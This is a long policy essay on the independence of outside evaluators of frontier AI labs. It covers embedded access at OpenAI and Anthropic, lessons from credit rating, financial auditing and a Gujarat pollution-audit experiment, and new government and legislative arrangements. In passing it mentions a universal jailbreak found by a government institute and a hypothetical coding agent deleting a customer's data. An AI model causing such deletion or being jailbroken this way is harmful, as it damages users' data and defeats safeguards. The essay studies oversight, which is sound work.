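Evaluators can search documents, and they can have AI models read for them, as METR and Redwood did with the Hugging Face transcripts. But an employee who already knows about a problem could direct them to the right document in a minute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She added that none of OpenAI's assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. For a small team, open access to staff and their conversations may be more useful than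 thousands of extra documents.

OpenAI's pilots are short but much larger than what came before. Apollo's six people will spend about 104 person-weeks at OpenAI over four months, compared with six person-weeks for METR and Redwood's exercise that summer. A six-week engagement like Transluce's is several times longer than many pre-release tests, but still too short to show whether a company keeps its commitments over several releases.

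Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year will make friends there and may start to accept the staff's explanations too easily. Bank examiners rotate partly for this reason. METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people who could notice if the team had become too sympathetic to the company. METR could bring in a new member every few months, with full access, to question the team's conclusions.

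### The company still chooses

Giving evaluators employee-like access has not changed who chooses them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost." An evaluator working inside the company has more access to lose than one that receives a model for a week.

Critics of the choice of METR, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say it is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement, Clubic reported. Shared views could lead METR to trust Anthropic too much, but they could also lead it to take the dangers more seriously than most auditors would. Its finding about the early warning threshold did not favor the company.

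Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly, asking whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even an honest embedded evaluator does not resolve this objection if Anthropic chose it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly accepts the point, since he now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. Until a law requires them, Anthropic could end the arrangement.

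The companies have some legitimate reasons for caution, such as the risk of leaks to competitors. OpenAI also told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a small project is a normal way to build trust. Security is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops, but a poor reason to screen which employees can approach them, because those employees already have the information and the evaluators are bound to keep it confidential.

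### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt employee-like access for independent evaluators. In its November announcement, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources listed include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. When Apollo studies a well-defined question about a particular model, it may see nearly everything an OpenAI researcher would.

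But employees can do much more than use resources assigned to one project. Suppose METR's evaluators, while studying the large training run, find a note suggesting that OpenAI had ignored a warning during a different run. An employee could ask about it on Slack, find the person responsible and request the other records. METR would probably have to ask OpenAI to widen the agreed scope first. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, also distinguishes employee-level access from "being hired to do a specific job."

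If Altman was also agreeing to Amodei's description of the role, OpenAI falls further short:

| Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|
| Ongoing access | Temporary projects, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo, with more planned |
| Employee-like access | Some employee resources; approved staff; no Slack |
| Verifying safety practices and commitments | In none of the four agreements, according to thezvi |
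| Reporting incidents | Partly, through Apollo's study of internal use and METR's study of one run |
| Assessing training as well as finished models | Yes |

OpenAI has not met the pledge on either reading. Korbak called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to quietly retract. The announcement did not mention the pledge and tied the program to the White House accord on AI safety, which makes Korbak's interpretation plausible. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still prove him wrong. It could do so fairly easily by giving one assessor a standing role, letting any employee speak to that assessor in private, and allowing the assessor to check whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

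Anthropic comes much closer to keeping its own promise, at least with METR, although Amodei's essay did not mention the exceptions for customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Readers can also judge the arrangement by METR's November findings, which are public. OpenAI said in November that its assessors' reports were still to come. If their work began when OpenAI signed the agreements, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December 2026 and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Apollo's reports should be especially useful for testing OpenAI's terms, because Apollo can say whether OpenAI refused to confirm anything its employees had told Apollo's team.

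## What do auditing and credit rating teach about who should pay?

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but says that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from governments. People have long argued over the same question in credit rating and auditing. Companies that sell bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and companies that sell shares pay the auditors who check their accounts. Both arrangements contributed to disasters in the 2000s. Lawmakers then changed a lot about how raters and auditors work, but left the companies paying. Researchers in India changed who pays and measured the effects.

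### How bond issuers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals. In the 1930s, US regulators began using ratings to decide which bonds banks could hold. The economist Lawrence White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that such rules pushed three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, to the center of the bond market and so virtually guaranteed that their mistakes would do serious damage.

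In the early 1970s, the main credit rating agencies began charging the companies that issued bonds, an arrangement known as the issuer-pays model. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share rating manuals without paying. The unexpected bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had also frightened investors, which gave issuers more reason to pay someone to vouch for them. Issuers already needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated banks and insurers.

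*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) compares the two payment models in theory. It finds that charging investors is efficient if the agencies can stop people from using ratings without paying. Otherwise the agencies produce too little information. AI evaluation has the same problem, because everyone benefits from learning that an AI model is dangerous, including those who didn't help pay for the test.

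The switch also created a natural experiment, because for several years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P started charging issuers in 1974, when S&P's ratings rose to about the same level. The timing suggests that who paid S&P affected its judgment, though the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong.

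### How banks shopped for ratings

In the years before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time and sold investors the right to the payments. They divided these rights into layers, and the investors in the top layer got their money first. Many investors would buy the top layer only if a credit rating agency gave it the highest grade, AAA.

A bank could show its plans to several agencies, see what rating each was likely to give, and pay only the agencies whose ratings it used. It could also adjust the mix of loans until the top layer just qualified for the rating it wanted. Shopping for ratings inflates the published ones even if every agency is honest, just as picking the best of several private scores inflates results on Chatbot Arena. A strict agency also loses business each time a rival is more generous.

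The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Rating these securities had been very profitable. Demos, an advocacy group that wanted to reform the rating agencies, noted that Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007.

Defenders of the issuer-pays model point out that agencies had charged issuers for more than three decades before the mortgage crisis without a disaster on that scale. One explanation is that thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so losing any one of them would do an agency little harm. But a small number of banks created most of the mortgage securities, and each could take a lot of repeat business elsewhere. The securities were also so complicated that outsiders had trouble checking the ratings. Frontier AI evaluators likewise have a few large clients, whose products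 are hard to judge from outside.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that found signs of bias inside the agencies:

- John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at one agency that judged securities made from repackaged debt. The team that monitored old ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued new ones. The gap between the two predicted later downgrades.
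- Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Who pays credit rating agencies doesn't explain all their faults. According to slides published by Competition Policy International, the agencies are slow to change ratings because investors prefer them to be stable.

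More competition among rating agencies can make it easier for companies to shop for favorable ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch won business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults in the industries where Fitch grew most. Xia later found a more encouraging result with Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. After it began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative.

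For AI, this suggests that a second evaluator helps if it doesn't need the developer's business, but several evaluators competing for OpenAI's next contract could make the problem worse.

### Why the model survived the crisis

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to collect fees upfront. A bank then had to pay an agency even if the bank disliked the likely rating. This weakened the agency's incentive to be lenient on that deal, but the agency could still hope that leniency would get it hired for the next one.

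The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect credit rating agencies, required regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, limited the other services agencies could sell to clients, and made agencies easier to sue. The agencies responded to the last change by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in the legal documents for certain new bonds. Because the SEC required those documents to include ratings, issuers could not sell the bonds. The SEC quickly suspended its requirement.

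Congress came close to ending rating shopping. The Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board choose the agency that first rated each complex security. The final law ordered a study instead. The SEC published the study in 2012 and never set up the system.

Issuers still pay partly because of the free-rider problem, since nobody has found a way to make all the investors who use a rating contribute to its cost. Governments also kept relying on ratings. In 2020, the Progressive Policy Institute pointed out that the Federal Reserve was using them to decide which company bonds it could buy during the pandemic. Two committees advising the SEC had been examining the issuer-pays model just before the pandemic, a decade after Dodd-Frank.

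### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which exceeded $8 billion. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Enron was far below that threshold for Andersen as a whole, but it mattered much more to the Houston partners who managed its account. Accenture also faces the risk that Anthropic will matter more to the people managing its account than to the firm as a whole. Early in 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and one recorded that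 its fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen also removed Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from Enron's work after Enron complained about him.

Andersen's reputation did not protect investors either. An auditor depends on its reputation, but the people managing one client's account may still risk it. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

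### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Its main remedies for auditors of public companies were:

- A new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them.
- Auditors can no longer sell most consulting services to companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
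- A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, in place of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks.

Companies still pay for their own audits. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to force companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress only required audit firms to change the partner in charge. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also makes public companies pay a levy, but it funds the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, rather than the audits themselves.

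The evidence is strongest for outside inspection. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, and that these tended to be worse than the ones that stayed.

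Inspection has not made audits reliably good. The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB deliberately picks many risky audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, this is a poor result two decades after the reform.

The evidence that the other remedies worked is less clear. DeFond and two colleagues studied audits from before the law and found no link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. Some evidence from China supports partner rotation. Lennox and colleagues found that auditors there corrected more errors in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Hiring by committee is hard to judge because listed companies had to adopt it at about the same time.

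Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked one another. Weeks after Enron collapsed, its auditor, Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte, had reviewed and approved Andersen's quality controls. This is a worrying precedent for AI evaluators who hope to police themselves.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They had just tested such a reform themselves with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

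In 1996, Gujarat began requiring its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who cheated. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

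The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These are called back-checks.
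4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at ordinary plants, where auditors did not expect them. The results for airborne dust are especially clear:

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Ordinary plants | Plants in the new system |
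|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors at ordinary plants reported numbers just low enough to pass. They reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the dust limit, but back-checks showed that 59% did.

Across all the pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which left about 6% of readings falsely reported.

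Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and the same firm reported compliance less often under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to the character of its staff.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than ordinary plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty ordinary plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

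Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This happened because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when pollution was over 10 times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits changed plants' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on the findings. No one has comparable power over most AI releases, so a more honest evaluation might not make a model safer.

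### Was it the money?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

They do have weaker evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks. Auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at an ordinary plant became more accurate at ordinary plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused the changes.

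Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor paid from a pool would still want a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the work if nobody checked. Back-checks would be less effective if a plant could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

METR has adopted only one part of this package: someone other than the company it assesses pays for its work. The developer still chooses METR as its evaluator, and nobody repeats a random sample of METR's unreleased work. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that refusing fees is enough, and they suggest that letting developers choose their evaluator could do similar damage to letting them pay it.

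The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and accountants work from detailed, settled rules. AI evaluators have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to settle most disputes, and METR alone produced time horizons of 11 and 270 hours for one model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A back-check could expose an invented result, but it would be hard to use one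 to show that an evaluator had judged too leniently.

Financial auditors can also insist on seeing a company's books. If the company refuses, they can withhold a clean opinion, which a listed company needs. An AI developer can usually release its model anyway, as Anthropic did when Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Control over access therefore gives AI developers leverage over evaluators, just as payment does.

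Investors can sue an auditor whose negligence cost them money. AI evaluators face little risk of such lawsuits, partly because their reports rarely contain assurances that the public could rely on in court. Liability might make evaluators more careful. But after Dodd-Frank exposed rating agencies to more liability, they refused to let bond issuers quote their ratings in offering documents, which suggests that liability could also make evaluators say less. A single lawsuit could also ruin a small nonprofit.

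The number of clients may be the hardest difference to overcome. Suppose an evaluator earns all its income from five frontier developers that pay equal amounts. Each supplies 20%, which exceeds a 15% limit. To stay within the limit, the evaluator would need at least seven equal clients or a quarter of its income from elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that AI may need a higher limit.

### What AI's reformers have borrowed

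*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed attempt to apply these lessons to AI. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, led the work with contributors from 27 other institutions, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The contributors included staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for outside assessment.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

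| Level | Length | What the auditor can conclude | Independence rules | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | There are no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Direct evidence supports most claims in the areas examined | Breaks before changing sides, varied sources of revenue, public contract terms | $1 million or more |
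| AAL-3 | Several years | Most attempts to hide problems would fail | The audited company cannot be the source of payment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Even determined deception would probably fail | Several independently selected teams | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They called their cost estimates very uncertain.

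Many of the independence rules proposed for AI auditors come from finance. Under these proposals, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Standard contracts should make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board should inspect the auditors. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst.

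The paper says that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, but it forbids payment by the audited company only at AAL-3, a level that nobody could yet provide. Under the two levels it recommends now, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor. The paper called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 but didn't recommend one. Anthropic's agreement to pay Accenture directly, announced that September, was a step in the wrong direction.

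AEF-1 is a more modest standard that evaluators can follow now. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and three other organizations founded in December 2025. The standard allows evaluators to accept fees from developers but bans payment that depends on results. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts such as financial dependence, and says they should control their own methods.

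SecureBio has published how it applies AEF-1. In each public report, it states whether anyone funded the work and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It has also added its own rules, such as publishing corrections when it finds errors.

AEF-1 bans payment that depends on an evaluation's results, which does roughly what Cuomo's upfront fees did for credit ratings. Evaluators, like rating agencies, still have a reason to please clients who might hire them again. Disclosure helps readers notice this incentive but doesn't remove it. Because evaluators wrote the standard and apply it to themselves, it is closer to the accounting profession's self-regulation before Enron than to oversight by the PCAOB, the audit regulator created afterward.

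### Which incentive does each reform remove?

Apollo asks developers for fees, while METR relies on donors. Several other arrangements are possible:

| Arrangement | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, agreed in advance | Earning more for a favorable result | Pleasing the developer to get the next contract |
| Voluntary pool | Depending on one developer's payments | Pleasing the developer if it still chooses, or the contributors as a group |
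| Compulsory levy | Fearing that developers will withdraw the money | Pleasing the developer if it still chooses, or whoever hands out the money |
| Random assignment | Becoming known for leniency to win work | Doing careless work, taking bribes, or protecting access |
| Random back-checks | Expecting that nobody will notice a false result | Being lenient where experts disagree |
| Payment by insurers | Depending on the developer's fees | Neglecting harms the insurer would not have to cover |

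Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary pool, the AI Assessment Fund, that frontier developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would start it with money from its founding members. The fund could begin quickly because it needs no new law. But an evaluator that criticized the whole industry would be criticizing all of its funders, and they could stop paying. If each developer still picked its own evaluator, the pool would change only how the money reached that evaluator.

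A levy deals with the first two problems, because companies cannot stop paying when they dislike a report. It would also be cheap. If five developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, they would pay $25 million a year in total, a small fraction of what Anthropic and Accenture have promised for their joint safety work. Somebody would still have to distribute the money fairly. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. A single levy fund could break the first rule, as Epoch's reliance on Coefficient Giving arguably does now.

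*Frontier AI Auditing* describes insurers as promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive should work best for common and moderate losses, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's data. An insurance policy has a maximum payout, so an insurer has less reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost 10 times that maximum or 1,000 times.

Random assignment is the only arrangement in the table that stops the developer from choosing its evaluator, so it would be the most valuable addition to what METR already does. It would be difficult in a field this small. A lottery between SecureBio and Apollo makes no sense for a biology test, because only SecureBio specializes in biology, and a developer that knows only two organizations are qualified can try to please both. The lottery would have to run separately for each specialty, and some specialties would need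 more evaluators first.

Back-checks would also need to cover more of the work than they did in Gujarat. Suppose an independent team repeats a random 20% of an evaluator's tests and always notices a false result. An evaluator that falsifies 10 results has an 89% chance of being caught at least once:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

An evaluator that falsifies only two test results has a 36% chance of being caught. To raise that to 89%, the team would have to repeat about two thirds of the tests. Pollution auditors take many readings at many plants, but an AI evaluator may need to slightly distort only one or two important findings a year.

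Developers could still try a small version of the Gujarat system. They could pay into a fund, let an outsider draw the evaluator for some releases from a qualified list, and have a second team repeat the tests that most affected the conclusion. Comparing these releases with ordinary ones would provide some of the first direct evidence on whether choosing and paying the evaluator affects AI evaluations. But a developer in a voluntary trial could withdraw if it disliked its assigned evaluator, whereas a Gujarat plant had to accept its assigned auditor, and the state could cut off its electricity if it filed no audit.

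## What do governments and laws add to evaluators' independence?

Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the backing of a state regulator that could make factories accept them. Governments have given AI evaluators much less help. The British and American institutes test models themselves and work with nonprofits such as METR, but they too have mostly relied on developers' consent. Newer laws give evaluators some rights, though most still let developers choose their own assessors.

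### How institutes and nonprofits work together

UK AISI partners with and funds METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. METR says it also belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force.

Governments gain expertise they would struggle to hire. But METR is also helping a regulator decide how to judge the kind of work METR does. If the AI Office adopts METR's methods, rival evaluators with different methods may find it harder to be taken seriously.

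UK AISI built Inspect, free software for writing and running tests, and METR moved its time horizon tests to it in January 2026. Sharing software makes it easier for evaluators to repeat one another's work, but a flaw in Inspect could distort results at several organizations at once.

The two governments have also tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model in late 2024. People move between nonprofits and government too. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit where METR began, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024.

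In 2025 the US institute made a different kind of arrangement, agreeing to design tests with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Developers could volunteer to have Scale run the tests, then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that this would save governments the cost of building their own testing systems. The arrangement also let developers withhold bad results from the institute that had helped design the tests.

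A few months later, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Any other developer using the arrangement would then have been showing its unreleased model to a company nearly half owned by a competitor. A government can't keep its partner independent without some say over who buys it.

### What the institutes have and lack

Government institutes don't need to collect fees from developers or persuade donors that their work is exciting. They can also use classified information. To judge whether a model would help build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know how real attackers work and what currently stops them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes this as state evaluators' special contribution. A warning from a government is also harder for a company to dismiss than one from a small nonprofit.

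But the institutes have had no general right to test a model before release. This shows in the time they get. The British institute described three tiers of testing:

- Light, automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests, which add manual work by experts, take one to two weeks.
- Deep tests, which can include experiments on whether a model helps people do something dangerous, take several weeks.

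Anthropic gave the institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The institute estimated that this was too short to complete even the lightest tier with proper checks. Anthropic later gave it no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that encourages developers to give the government 30 days with advanced models before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry pushback, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order. If developers agree to it, 30 days is still much longer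 than most evaluators get.

### Depending on a government

An evaluator that takes public money no longer has to please a developer, but it may have to please ministers. Although governments want safe AI, they also want AI companies to invest in their countries, and they use those companies' products.

The British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" on February 14, 2025. In the same announcement, the government said it would partner with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. The partnership does not seem to have silenced the institute, which has kept publishing unwelcome findings about leading developers, such as the universal jailbreak it found for GPT-5.5.

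The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September, it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but the institute has an interest in reaching them because it has orders to promote American AI.

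A draft bill released in June 2026 would write the institute into law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director. The bill would make the institute harder to abolish but no more independent of the administration.

Governments can also be more secretive than nonprofits. In September 2026, a coalition urged Trump, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), to release the confidential framework for reviewing models under his June order. Readers of a heavily redacted METR report still learn that a review took place and what METR concluded, but the public may learn neither if the government reviews a model under secret rules.

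Public funding works best as one source among several. A government has little reason to protect a particular company's reputation, so its money is useful when an evaluator has to criticize OpenAI or Anthropic. Public money is less useful when the evaluator has to criticize the country's AI industry as a whole, or the government's own decision to trust a model.

### Europe's code and the Commission's own power

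The EU's AI Act lets developers do their own testing. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to more than that. The code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the Act. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

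The first exception depends on the developer's own judgment about safety, which an outside evaluation might have shown to be wrong. The second is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but a developer could make it apply more often by offering terms that good evaluators refuse.

The Code has stronger rules on evaluators' working conditions. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyze their test questions without permission. The second rule addresses the problem of evaluators having to expose private tests on the developer's servers. Developers report the results to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

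Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either to check whether a company is complying when its documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a company for refusing access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

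This is the closest thing in AI to the Gujarat regulator's power, because the developer neither picks nor pays the evaluator. But it is meant for investigating cases where something already looks wrong. The Act does not require the Commission to test every model before release or to publish its findings.

### California designates evaluators

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations."

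The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. A designated organization must not depend on the company it assesses for operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from that company's control. It may accept payment from the company at "reasonable market rates" if the payment does not depend on the result. Apollo's fee policy would fit these terms almost exactly.

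The law does not require developers to hire these organizations or anyone to publish an assessment, and it gives the organizations no right of access. An earlier version would have created a commission to set minimum standards for AI systems and more demanding ones for safety, according to a California State Assembly committee. The legislature removed the commission, and the agency that replaced it must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but they will also advise on which organizations are fit to assess their employers.

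Designation could still have some effect. The state can suspend an evaluator for conflicts of interest or for misrepresenting its work, and each evaluator must report annually on changes in its funding. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the law treats a past audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives developers a reason to buy an audit and to prefer a favorable one.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

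Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit them annually, starting in 2028. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

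Under the Illinois bill, as MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* described it before it became law, an auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary.

When auditors check a company against its own promises, vague promises are easier to pass. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 20 days before release but tests for only 18, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and tests for two. The auditor could report a failure at the first and compliance at the second. The law requires companies to have and publish a framework, so outsiders can at least see how little the second developer promised.

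The audit rule may not survive until 2028 in its present form. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Justice Department was ordered to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. When the department and xAI sued over a Colorado AI law, the state replaced it before any court ruled. The replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

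### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed proposal for AI audits in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It has two levels of outside review.

The first is an annual audit like Illinois's. It would apply to frontier developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the terms cannot depend on the audit's result. Neither can have a financial interest in the other. The bill's definitions do not cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture.

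The second level covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed verification organization, which would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate as well as whether it keeps its promises. The organization would also review risks from models the developer uses internally, which Apollo and METR have both said ordinary testing misses.

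Several of the rules deal directly with problems evaluators have now:

- The developer must provide the records, staff and systems the evaluator reasonably needs. Refusing could cost up to $1 million a day.
- The evaluator must report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could not quietly bury it.
- The developer publishes the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must describe and justify each redaction.
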